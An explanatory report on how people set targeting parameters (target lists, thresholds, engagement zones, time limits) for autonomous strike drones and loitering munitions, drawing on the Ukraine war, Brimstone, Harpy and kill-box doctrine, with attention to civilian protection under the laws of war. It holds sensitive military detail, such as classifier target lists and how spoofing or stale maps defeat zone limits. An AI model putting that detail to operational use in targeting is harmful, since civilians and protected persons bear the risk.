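# How Targeting Parameters Are Set Before Launch in Autonomous Strike Drones

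## What a person decides before launch and what the drone decides afterwards

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive to a target and usually destroys itself in the attack. Some are loitering munitions, which can wait and search over an area before diving. Many of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are smaller and cheaper "first-person-view" (FPV) craft, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. A growing number of strike drones also carry a classifier, a trained program that sorts objects in the camera image into a fixed list of types, such as "tank" or "truck". With a classifier on board, a drone can keep searching for a target when nobody on the ground can see its video. People then control the choice of target only through the targeting parameters, which are the instructions they gave the drone before launch.

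### One strike, three ways

Suppose a unit hears that enemy trucks are using a track behind a tree line, and a commander wants one destroyed.

In the oldest arrangement, a pilot steers the drone for the whole flight. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the crew for one FPV drone hitting one target at three to six people. They include the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds and the radio environment, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. To hit a truck, for example, the pilot finds it, looks at it and dives, but can still turn away in the last seconds if it turns out to be full of villagers. The crew decides very little before take-off, and the attack depends on a radio link that carries pictures to the pilot and commands to the drone.

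With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone out and picks the target, but the drone steers itself for the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer, in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash on the monitor that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. On this model, the onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres.

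The tracking technique can be quite simple. The software can follow a patch of the image that a person has selected without identifying what it shows, which the Kyiv Independent compared to the focus tracking on any decent camera. The Fourth Law's drone software also recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects, but this helps a pilot, who chooses the target.

Suppose the same commander sends a drone against the same trucks, but no pilot will see the track. Before launch, somebody tells the drone what to look for and where. The drone flies to the area and begins automatic target recognition, which CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) divides into three steps: detecting that something is there, classifying it, and tracking it as it moves. If the object fits the instructions, the drone attacks. This is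 autonomous target selection, because people decided to attack trucks on that track but left the drone to select the particular truck.

### The settings

Five kinds of setting largely control such an attack. The first is the list of target types. Each type needs a target profile, which describes the object in terms a sensor can detect, because the drone has no other information about it. The second is the confidence threshold. A classifier gives each identification a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system does not treat anything below the threshold as a target.

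The engagement zone, which soldiers sometimes loosely call a kill box, is the area inside which the drone may attack. It comes with a time limit because the planners' information about the zone goes out of date. A track that was empty at noon may have a bus on it at three. Someone also has to decide what the drone does if it finds no qualifying target before the time or the battery runs out. It might fly home, come down somewhere harmless or destroy itself in the air.

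All of these describe kinds of object, places and times, but the laws of war use different categories. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a warring party's armed forces other than medics and chaplains, and the enemy may attack them even when they are not fighting. Everyone else is a civilian, and the law protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A fighter who has surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), and nobody may attack them unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives, which are objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage.

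A person's membership, conduct and intention determine which of these categories they fall into, but a classifier works from appearance. The same pickup can carry mortar rounds in the morning and a farmer's family in the afternoon, and a classifier that labels it a "truck" is correct both times. A pilot watching live video may also misjudge what a truck is carrying, but can look at that particular truck. The person who chooses the drone's settings has to make the judgement before launch, for every truck that might pass while the drone is overhead.

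### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly describes these arrangements by the human's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding, deciding and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a person watching it intervenes. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it.

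Even careful writers use these terms inconsistently. In March 2025, CSIS described Ukrainian practice as "human-in-the-loop" because people made the engagement decisions, which fits the usual meaning. But the same passage said that operators could override autonomous functions, which is what most people mean by "human-on-the-loop".

A weapon can also change category during flight without any change to its software, which the labels don't reflect. With terminal guidance, a human is in the loop when the target is chosen. If jamming then cuts the link, the human is out of the loop for the last few hundred metres, and nobody can call the drone off if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. A supervisor "on" the loop likewise can't monitor the drone or intervene once the link is lost.

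When all the human decisions come before launch, the phrase "out of the loop" doesn't settle how much people decided. A critic can say that the human is out of the loop, because no person approved the attack on this truck or could have prevented it. A commander can answer that people decided everything that mattered when they limited the drone to trucks on this track in the next half hour. Both descriptions are accurate, because the critic is talking about the decision to hit one object and the commander about the decision to hit a kind of object.

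The United States draws its line at the moment of activation. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as CSIS quotes it, covers weapons that once activated can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Because of the word "further", a weapon that makes the final selection itself stays in this category even if its settings are very strict. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and CSIS wants the directive to cover the command software that assigns targets as well as the munitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July article on the legal site Just Security, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is more informative to ask who chose a particular target, when, on what information, and whether anyone could still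 have stopped the attack.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards the third arrangement

Jamming overwhelms a drone's radio link with noise. CSIS calls that link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share, because most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose it. In a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, CSIS estimated that manually flown drones succeed around 10 to 20 percent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation around 70 to 80 percent. With autonomous navigation, a unit could expect to use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from people who build and use the technology, not results from a controlled trial, but they would have to be very wrong to remove the incentive to adopt autonomous navigation.

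Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in charge, because they trail a thin cable and need no radio. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, describes both armies turning to such drones in 2024 and early 2025, when automatic homing was proving unreliable. It also notes that wire-guided munitions are decades old. But the cable limits the drone's range, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

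Terminal guidance also helps, provided the link lasts until the target comes into view, but often it doesn't. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer said in summer 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, that Russian forces had placed their jammers along the front line rather than beside the likely targets, so pilots had trouble keeping contact from launch. A pilot who loses the picture that early can't select a target, so without a cable the mission either fails or goes to a drone that can find its own target. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that his organisation was already working on the assumption that pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones.

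Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another reason to pursue autonomy, and it would remain one even without jamming. A method that needs several people for each drone cannot grow faster than the supply of crews. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, has described full autonomy as a way to multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", the Kyiv Independent reported.

### How common each arrangement is in late 2026

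In mid-2026, crews still usually steered drones by hand until impact. CSIS described a crew of three to six as typical for both sides at that time and estimated that drones flew roughly 80 percent of strike missions. Other methods had started on a small scale. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year.

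Terminal guidance has since spread to what can fairly be described as wide use. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side had used AI drones at scale, and a month earlier one Ukrainian developer had called the technology "raw". By mid-2026 CSIS was describing automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. In August the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), cited an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment and reported growing use of drones that finish the attack after jamming has cut the link. By late October dozens of Ukrainian units were flying the Fourth Law model that NPR saw. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation from late November, describes Russian drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep homing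 without their operators. None of these accounts gives the share of all strikes that use terminal guidance.

Autonomous target selection is much rarer and much harder to confirm. In March 2025 CSIS wrote that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, although the same paper described a Ukrainian company whose system could accept missions to find and attack targets within a specified zone. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian expert's account of a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator approving the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

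The mid-2026 CSIS paper states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" means that the drone plans its own route and decides both what to strike and how. A drone can pick one truck out of a preset zone without that much autonomy. By November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN were reporting, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that Russian drones and cruise missiles able to search for and choose their own targets had appeared. Reports also describe a few such attacks in 2024 and 2026.

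Ukrainian makers have been near the same point for some time. In an interview from August 2025 or earlier, Azhnyuk told WhoWhatWhy that his company was testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them on their own. In October 2026 he told NPR that this type of software can choose a target autonomously, while the company's head of testing insisted that humans select the targets. Both statements can be true, because software can include a function long before anyone admits to using it.

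### Where the evidence comes from

Almost everything in the public record comes from people with a stake in it. Manufacturers want orders, and when they let reporters watch, they choose the field, the pilot and the car. Each army describes its own weapons as effective and under control and the enemy's as reckless, and much of what is public about Russian drones comes from Ukrainian specialists and intelligence officers. Independent institutes add judgement, but they rely on interviews with the same people, whose answers vary a good deal. In spring 2025, CSIS gave an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, while a developer whose remarks the Institute for the Study of War relayed said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Combat footage is a partial check. One video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle and then veer off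 into a pile of debris, and Breaking Defense reported around that time that new expert analysis had cast doubt on both sides' boasts of the previous autumn about AI targeting. The settings are the hardest thing to check. A wreck can show that a drone carried a camera and a processor capable of recognising a truck, but it is much less likely to reveal which target types were on the list or where the threshold was set, because that information is stored in software, and Ukrainian makers at least encrypt theirs so that nobody who recovers a drone can read it.

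## What makers and armed forces say about choosing target types

Makers keep their confidence thresholds private but advertise target types, because buyers want to know what a weapon can find. Most public information about target types comes from brochures, briefing slides and trade-press interviews, so it reveals more about what weapons can recognise than about what commanders allow them to attack.

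### Who decides what goes on the list

Developers decide which target types a weapon can recognise. For a camera drone, they collect images, label the objects in them and train the classifier on the result. Soldiers who want a type the developers left out must wait for new software. Radar-guided weapons have a similar limit. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a squadron leader's briefing on the British Brimstone missile, listed sea targets, urban environments and man-made structures as future work on the missile's algorithms rather than as options a crew could switch on.

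A military command then decides which of the recognisable types its forces may attack, and in what circumstances. Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* (2024) distinguishes a person's consent to one attack from authority to strike whole target types, which would naturally come from the command. Finally, an operator preparing a mission enables some of the permitted types and perhaps ranks them, so that the drone skips a truck while it still has time to find a tank.

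Only the developers' part in choosing target types is well documented. Operators' settings are public for a few weapons, notably Brimstone and Israel's Harpy, but the documents describe the available settings, not those used in a particular war. The command's role in approving target types is mostly inferred. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examined 24 of these weapons and could not establish the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may shoot) for any of them. Commands restrict other weapons by target and place, so they very probably restrict these too. Outsiders can look up a maker's list of recognisable target types, but not an army's list of approved ones.

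### Harpy and the radar that has to be on

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Radar crews could defeat earlier radar-hunting missiles by switching off their radars, but a weapon that loitered could wait for them to switch on again. Before launch, the launch crew gives the Harpy a route, an area to circle and the frequency bands to search for. It can stay in the air for nine hours. If it detects a matching signal, it dives at the source, and if the signal stops, it can break off and resume circling. The crew doesn't have to know where the radar is, or even whether the area contains one.

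Few civilian objects could match this profile by accident. Buses and farmers emit nothing the Harpy can home in on, but airports and merchant ships use radar, so the risk to them depends largely on which bands the crew chooses. The profile also describes something the target is doing, so a radar stops matching as soon as its operators switch it off. A tank looks the same after its crew climbs out to surrender, so a profile based on its appearance would still match while the crew stood beside it.

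The Harpy family also provides a rare public example of a ranking. Watts and Bode (2023) write in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the companion to their report, that a crew can program the newer Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or come down in a chosen area if it can't find the target the operator designated. Bode and Watts could not verify whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

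IAI's next design, the Harop, unveiled in 2009, added a camera that sends video to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the dive. The camera widened the range of targets because they no longer need to emit a signal. In 2016, according to Watts and Bode, a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that Azerbaijan had used a Harop against a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. A radar-seeking profile could not have matched the bus, which, if the account is right, was targeted because of who was on board.

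The Mini Harpy of 2019 has both a radar-seeking sensor and a camera. According to one description in the catalogue, it attacks radars "fully autonomously" but relies on a person when it uses the camera against targets that emit nothing. That division makes sense because a radio signal in a known band identifies its source far better than an outline on a video screen does. IAI's own statement is less specific and presents the autonomous and human-controlled modes simply as two ways to operate the weapon.

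### Brimstone and the school bus

In 1982, when NATO expected to face columns of Soviet armour, Britain set out the requirement that led to the Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a missile that a fast jet could fire and then fly away from, without anyone holding a laser on the target. In what CSIS calls its indirect mode, the crew fires the missile towards targets they cannot see. Its radar scans the ground, recognition software evaluates the returns, and the missile attacks a vehicle inside an area set beforehand.

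Mulholland's unclassified briefing lists the data that go into the Brimstone missile: a target position, the points where it starts and stops searching, a self-destruct point and an attack mode. Target type isn't on the list. In the mode for attacking a column, each missile takes a different vehicle in the line, so the crew allocates targets by position, not by type. The briefing describes Brimstone as highly effective against tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence units. The seeker's software seems to have defined this group, and the crew seems to have accepted all of it, although an unclassified briefing may well omit details.

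The RAF fired 22 Brimstone missiles in its 2005 trials and scored 21 hits. Mulholland doesn't mention whether the test ranges held any vehicles that the missile was supposed to ignore, so the result shows how reliably Brimstone hit vehicles but not how well it distinguished targets from other vehicles.

British forces were by then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where their opponents mixed with civilians and drove the same kinds of vehicles. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* (2012) explains that a school bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents had much the same radar signature. The rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which made the missile unusable. In 2007 the RAF urgently requested a second seeker that follows a laser. Someone points the laser at a chosen object, and the missile flies to the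 reflection. This dual-mode version entered service in December 2008.

The RAF's chief, Sir Glenn Torpy, didn't mention school buses when he told FlightGlobal and other media that the change would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The two explanations fit together quite well. A profile strict enough to match only armour would have found very little to attack in Afghanistan, where the insurgents had hardly any, and one loose enough to match their pickups would have matched the bus too. No setting in between would have worked better, because the pickup and the bus differed in who was inside. The laser had another use, since MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) recommends it for stationary targets that show up poorly or not at all on radar.

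Defense Media Network concluded that "fire and forget" was no longer acceptable, but the RAF had returned to it in Libya in September 2011. The UK Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) reports that Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstone missiles in one salvo, with radar guiding each to a separate vehicle. This was the technique's first use in combat, and seven or eight vehicles were burning afterwards. Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* gives the number of missiles as 24 and adds that the original, radar-only model was first used in combat in Libya.

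NATO had already located a large concentration of the old regime's armoured vehicles near the southern Libyan town of Sebha. That is presumably why commanders accepted a mode that their rules had ruled out for use among traffic in Afghanistan. The episode is about as close as the public record comes to showing how command approval works in practice. The missile had the same capability in both wars, but in Libya people were more confident that anything resembling a vehicle in the target area would be military.

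### A list with cars on it

Cameras have since widened target profiles much further. ZIR System, a Ukrainian developer, makes a module for FPV drones that recognises objects in the video and can follow several at once. The developer described it in an interview for Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones*, apparently in late 2024. The classifier, trained on a purpose-built database, recognises infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. (The article counts these eight types as seven.) The module costs about $50 more than conventional homing.

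None of the eight labels refers to a side, although Militarnyi calls this recognising "enemy targets". "Tank" comes closest to establishing that an object is military, but Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and have both put captured ones back into service, so an accurate identification could lead to fratricide. Artillery and air defence systems raise the same difficulty. "Armoured vehicle" is a looser term because it also covers some ambulances and police vehicles, and the armoured cars that aid workers and journalists use near a front line.

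The target type "truck" does not specify the cargo, and "car" and "minivan" give almost no military information. Soldiers near the front drive ordinary cars and vans, which is presumably why the developers included them, and an attack on one may be lawful. But the facts that would make it lawful must come from another source, such as a reconnaissance drone that saw soldiers get in, or reliable knowledge that civilians no longer use the road.

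"Infantry" raises a different problem because the label means that a person is a soldier, but the camera shows only a human figure, perhaps with a helmet or a rifle. Militarnyi doesn't report whether the classifier learned from the database to separate soldiers from other people or just to find people. Even a classifier that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would correctly apply "infantry" to a wounded soldier or to one with his hands up, and both may be *hors de combat*.

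The list has no labels for objects the drone should not attack. A classifier can ignore objects it doesn't recognise, and the developers may have trained this one on pictures of civilian objects as counter-examples. If they didn't, it might label an ambulance as a "minivan", which is probably the closest match on the list.

Bode and Watts, drawing on proposals from the International Committee of the Red Cross, want states to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and to limit them to objects that are military by nature. This rule would allow the air-defence radars that the Harpy targets. From ZIR's list, it would allow tanks, artillery and air defence systems, and probably armoured vehicles. It would exclude infantry, cars and minivans, as well as trucks unless the classifier could reliably tell army trucks from other trucks.

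ZIR's product, as Militarnyi describes it, lets a pilot correct the software. The pilot flies the drone with a standard remote control and can select which of several tracked objects to hit, but may not have much time to do so. Automatic recognition works at 150 to 800 metres, depending on the type of target. The developer also says the drone can hit vehicles moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and a drone fast enough to catch one at that speed would cover 150 metres in less than nine seconds.

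The article doesn't mention whether a unit can switch off "car" and "infantry" before take-off and leave "tank" on. Such a switch would be easy to add, and a unit worried about hitting civilians would want it, but whether ZIR has one is a guess. The article also doesn't mention whether a command has to approve the target types. The company planned to have its system "codified", which in Ukraine allows the defence ministry to buy a product officially, but Militarnyi doesn't describe codification as a decision about which types of target soldiers may attack with it.

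### Two vaguer descriptions

Ukraine's defence ministry has been less specific than ZIR. In June 2026 it described "middle strike" drones that hit targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, and onboard systems then take over. They identify military equipment from visual patterns learned in training, put a tracking marker on anything they recognise as a valid target, and steer the final dive. The account doesn't list the target types or make clear who decided what counts as valid, or whether the operator can still reject a target after the handover.

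"Military equipment" may include trucks, which civilians also drive, although the term sounds much narrower than ZIR's cars and minivans. The drones belong to a programme called "Logistics Lockdown", which aims to cut Russian supply lines, and supplies travel by truck. If trucks are not on their target list, the drones will miss much of the supply traffic the programme aims to stop.

The ministry claims that its software reduces misidentification, by which it means attacks on decoys. The system compares shape, surface texture and heat to tell a real vehicle from a dummy. This avoids wasting drones on decoys, but it does not protect a civilian lorry, which is also a real vehicle with a warm engine.

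The public evidence on Russia's V2U comes from people who examined recovered drones, not from the maker. Khomenko (2025), in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, described an unnamed loitering munition that appears to be the V2U. Citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, Khomenko reported that it first appeared in strikes on Sumy in February 2025 and carried more than 100 gigabytes of visual information. This data could "potentially" allow it to classify and select targets without a person.

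The headline leaves out the important word "potentially". The drone also navigates by matching the terrain below against stored data, and detailed images of the ground take up a lot of space, so the size of the storage doesn't show whether it contains pictures of tanks or of fields. Analysts also suggested that the drone might compare the outlines it sees with reference data on board, which would be a target profile in the full sense. Khomenko gives no list of types. Outsiders at least know what ZIR's developers taught its classifier, while for the V2U even that has been reconstructed by the other side's experts.

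### Twenty-four weapons and their brochures

The catalogue that Watts and Bode published in April 2023 is the broadest attempt to find out how common such functions are. It covers 24 loitering munitions from companies in Australia, Britain, China, Israel, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. Bode and Watts explain in their report that they wanted to include the established producers, so eight of the weapons are Israeli and four are American. They also wanted newer producers and weapons that had seen combat. They kept a few weapons that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow, because those show what designers had in mind. They left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because it might not count as a loitering munition.

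That is a reasonable way to collect a varied set, but it isn't a random sample, so the counts can't be used to estimate percentages of the world's loitering munitions. All 24 weapons appeared to have some automatic navigation. At least eight had target or object recognition software, according to their makers or other descriptions. Fourteen could carry a fragmentation warhead, which is designed to kill people rather than pierce armour. Watts and Bode classed three of the weapons as mainly for hunting radars, eight as for attacking armour, and 13 as for use against soldiers and unarmoured vehicles.

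The widening of targets from radars to people is therefore visible across the industry, not just in one company's products. Armada International similarly observes that the autonomy of these weapons "didn't matter much" while they attacked radars, but became a moral problem as armies used them against people. With most of the 24 weapons for killing soldiers, however, an operator uses a screen to choose which soldiers to attack, according to the makers. Only five weapons are listed with both recognition software and a fragmentation warhead: the Alpagu, Drone40, Kargu-2, KUB-BLA and Switchblade 300. Those five could have a target profile for human beings, but the catalogue doesn't show whether they do.

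A target type can also depend on hardware that a crew changes in the field. Poland's Warmate takes either an anti-tank or an anti-personnel warhead. Bode and Watts list it as an anti-armour weapon in their report and as an anti-personnel weapon in the catalogue.

Watts and Bode had not used the weapons or watched anyone test them. They relied on public material, preferably from makers and defence ministries, and they call their entries indicative rather than definite. They write that the weapons may have "latent" functions, but "we cannot claim to know whether these capabilities have been fielded". An entry for target recognition is therefore some evidence that developers built the feature, but almost no evidence that a command approved its use. The entry might refer to software that crews use every day, a feature that every customer has disabled, or an exaggerated sales claim.

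The catalogue also dates from before cheap recognition modules became common. A survey of this kind could easily miss ZIR's product, because it is an add-on rather than a weapon. Its developer says it fits any FPV drone.

### Promises of control and advertisements for autonomy

Most makers in the catalogue present their weapons as having a human in the loop, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator abort an attack. DefendTex, the Australian firm behind Drone40, goes further and has said that its systems "will never be autonomous" and will always need a person to authorise an attack. Yet Drone40 is one of the eight weapons with some form of recognition software. Officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, have said that the technology for it to carry out a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

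Elbit Systems of Israel described its SkyStriker in a single sentence as "fully autonomous" and able to strike "operator-designated targets". Both can be true, because a weapon can fly, search and chase by itself after a person has picked the target. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, thinks that this is often all "autonomous" means in such advertising. Poland's WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for the Warmate, but the mode works on selected targets that the weapon follows by video, which sounds like terminal guidance. The company also says that the operator "has full control and bears full responsibility".

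In 2018 STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, advertised the drone's autonomous and manual modes and released a video in which it appears to identify a parked pickup and then hit it. After a UN report on the Kargu-2 in Libya drew worldwide attention in 2021, the company dropped "autonomous" from its description of the weapon and stressed that an operator carries out the strike. Bode and Watts think the company most likely changed how it described the drone rather than the drone itself.

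STM's denial partly supports them. Hakan Güleryüz, then its chief executive, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, and that its AI was mostly for navigation and for distinguishing humans, animals and vehicles. A drone that can tell these apart already has much of what it would need to follow a target profile. If so, the operator stays in charge because the software requires the button press, and an outsider can't check whether a customer could have that requirement removed.

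Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a House of Lords committee that makers play up autonomy in their marketing and play it down when international bodies such as the UN examine them. A maker's assurances also can't bind the army that buys the weapon, because the army writes its own rules of engagement. MBDA is unusually open about this in *Brimstone* (2017), a data sheet that advertises both an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement" and a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. A customer without strict rules can use the second mode and not keep a person in charge of each attack.

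## How engagement zones and time limits are drawn

When a weapon chooses which vehicle to attack, what it hits depends heavily on where and when people let it search. The fullest public guidance on drawing search areas is in American and NATO doctrine, the official manuals on how forces should operate. Officers wrote it mainly for crewed aircraft and could assume that someone would look at a target before attacking it.

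### What a kill box permits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the main American manual on the subject, defines a kill box as a block of ground and the air above it where forces may attack surface targets without further permission from the commander who set it up. Suppose jets are hunting supply trucks in an area that friendly artillery can also reach. Without a kill box, each crew would have to check before every attack that no shells were about to cross its path and that no friendly platoon was near the trucks. Commanders who open a kill box settle those questions once, by keeping friendly troops and uninvolved aircraft out and separating the participating aircraft from the artillery fire. The crews also don't need a controller to clear each attack.

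The commander whose operation the strikes support sets up the kill box after consulting superiors, subordinates and any other commanders it affects. Staffs then publish its type, start time and duration. There is no standard duration. Under NATO's airspace doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, such measures last as long as the airspace control order that announces them, or for another stated period. The order tells forces who may use which airspace and when, and it changes often. Staffs may have updated it up to 12 times a day at the start of past large wars, according to *Kill Box Update 2022*, an article by Fillman and DeFore (2022) for the American inter-service doctrine centre ALSA.

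Friendly troops are fairly safe from a kill box because they receive this order and stay out. Civilians don't receive it, so their safety depends on the crews, who must still identify what they attack even though they don't have to call headquarters first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and they give the same warning about free-fire areas. A farmer's truck inside the box is no more a lawful target than it was before the box opened.

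Planners can also close off parts of the kill box with no-fire areas. Any unit, however small, can establish one, for instance as a circle around a point on the map. In the October 2020 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland*, no-fire areas inside a kill box always take priority over the permission to attack. The Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations* lists a later clarification about kill boxes, but no change to that priority. Staffs keep a list of places that forces must not strike, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that civilians may die if nobody marks those places as areas on the map.

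Forces may fire into a no-fire area in two cases. The headquarters that set it up can approve a particular attack, and troops who come under fire from inside it can shoot back with the minimum force they need. Both require a person to judge the situation at the time, so a drone without a link to an operator would have to treat the area as closed without exception.

Less information is public about how staffs draw the boxes in practice. The detailed American manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution.

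### The looser meaning

Outside the manuals, a kill box or "kill zone" often means an area where a weapon may attack whatever it recognises. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith comments on a reported 2024 Ukrainian test and describes an operator who launches drones into a "geofenced" area, whose boundary is set in software. The operator decides only that "anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked". In Smith's version, a match with the target profile replaces the judgement a pilot in a doctrinal kill box has to make about whether a particular truck is a lawful target.

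The substitution matters much less for a radar-hunting Harpy than for a drone with "car" on its list.

NATO (2015) makes a similar distinction for air-defence weapons in its fire-support doctrine, between "weapons tight", when crews may fire only at targets they recognise as hostile, and "weapons free", when they may fire at anything they have not positively recognised as friendly. A drone that may attack every truck in a zone is closer to weapons free. It is arguably looser still, because its classifier cannot recognise friendly trucks if its labels don't distinguish sides.

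The loose meaning has some basis in military practice. According to Fillman and DeFore, planners in South Korea and West Germany devised kill boxes in the late 1970s to coordinate bombers, helicopters and artillery. But between 2001 and 2003, American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used "killboxes" as squares on a general reference grid, for navigation and surveillance as well as attack. Using a square did not imply any prior coordination. A 2005 manual began to restore the term's meaning as a coordination measure. In *Kill Box Update*, Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith (2008) admitted that recent attempts to refine the procedures may have confused the services. The software that produced the airspace orders could not include the new term, a problem nobody noticed until 2020.

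A named square on a military map may or may not come with a system of warnings and exclusions. Euromaidan Press reported an account by Ukraine's defence ministry of its "middle strike" drones, whose onboard systems take over in a designated target grid. In that account, the ministry doesn't explain who designates the grid, how long the designation lasts or which friendly units are told about it.

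### Four limits and the information behind them

Someone preparing a drone to search alone can set at least four limits, including the outer boundary of the search area. Drawing that boundary depends on knowing where the enemy, friendly troops and civilians are. Trenches may stay in place for weeks, but patrols move every few hours, and a successful attack can make the whole map outdated in an afternoon.

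No-strike areas inside the boundary mostly protect buildings, so their coordinates can stay correct for years, but how people use the buildings changes faster. A school cellar may become a shelter, or medics may move their aid post to an unlisted farmhouse. Someone has to notice these changes and redraw the map. In a Swedish test of recognition from the air, a person also drew the map. A no-strike area around a hospital also doesn't protect an ambulance once it leaves the grounds.

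The search can start and end at set points on the route or at set times. A start point keeps the drone from attacking something on the way out. Crews entered both a start point and an end point for the Brimstone missile. Choosing a good time depends on recent observations of the road, which can go out of date within minutes.

Engineers can estimate maximum flight time fairly well from the battery or fuel, the weather and the distance. That estimate hardly goes out of date, but it limits how old the other information can become before the drone uses it. Suppose a reconnaissance crew last saw the road half an hour before launch, the drone takes 20 minutes to arrive, and it may search for another 20. Its last possible attack would rely on a sighting that was 70 minutes old.

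Larger weapons can stay in the air much longer. NATO's 2015 doctrine gives loitering munitions a typical endurance of several hours over the target area, even at maximum range. If staffs updated the airspace order 12 times a day at even intervals, it would change twice during a four-hour search. A pilot can hear about the changes by radio, but a drone without a link keeps the zone it took off with. Headquarters can also fall behind. An American test in 2021 confirmed that staffs at every level still had to track by hand whether each kill box was open for fire.

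NATO's airspace doctrine also covers uncrewed aircraft that lose their link. These aircraft follow a preprogrammed plan, which may have them circle while they try to reconnect, divert to another airfield or return to base. The doctrine does not list attacking as an option. A drone built to search alone, however, may begin choosing a target when it loses its link.

### When the drone misjudges its own position

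All these limits are stored in the drone's memory as coordinates, so they work only if the drone can determine its position. Normally it would do this with a satellite navigation receiver, which compares the timing of signals from several satellites and calculates its position, usually to within a few metres. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. It can also imitate them, which is called spoofing, and cause the receiver to calculate a false position.

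Spoofing is a worse problem for an engagement zone than losing the satellite signal. Engineers can program a drone to abandon its search when the signal disappears, but a drone that fails to detect a false signal can calculate that it is inside the zone when it is not, and attack a target outside it.

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its own speed, heading and acceleration. Small errors in each measurement add up, so the estimate gets worse the further the drone flies. Terrain matching can correct it. The Ukrainian ministry describes cameras that pick out roads, rivers and the shape of the landscape, and an onboard computer that compares these features with satellite images stored before take-off. A good match removes most of the accumulated error, though the ministry gives no accuracy figures. Matching is probably harder over wide, uniform fields, under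 snow, or where shelling has changed the ground since the satellite image was taken. A wrong match could also put the drone in the wrong place without any sign of failure.

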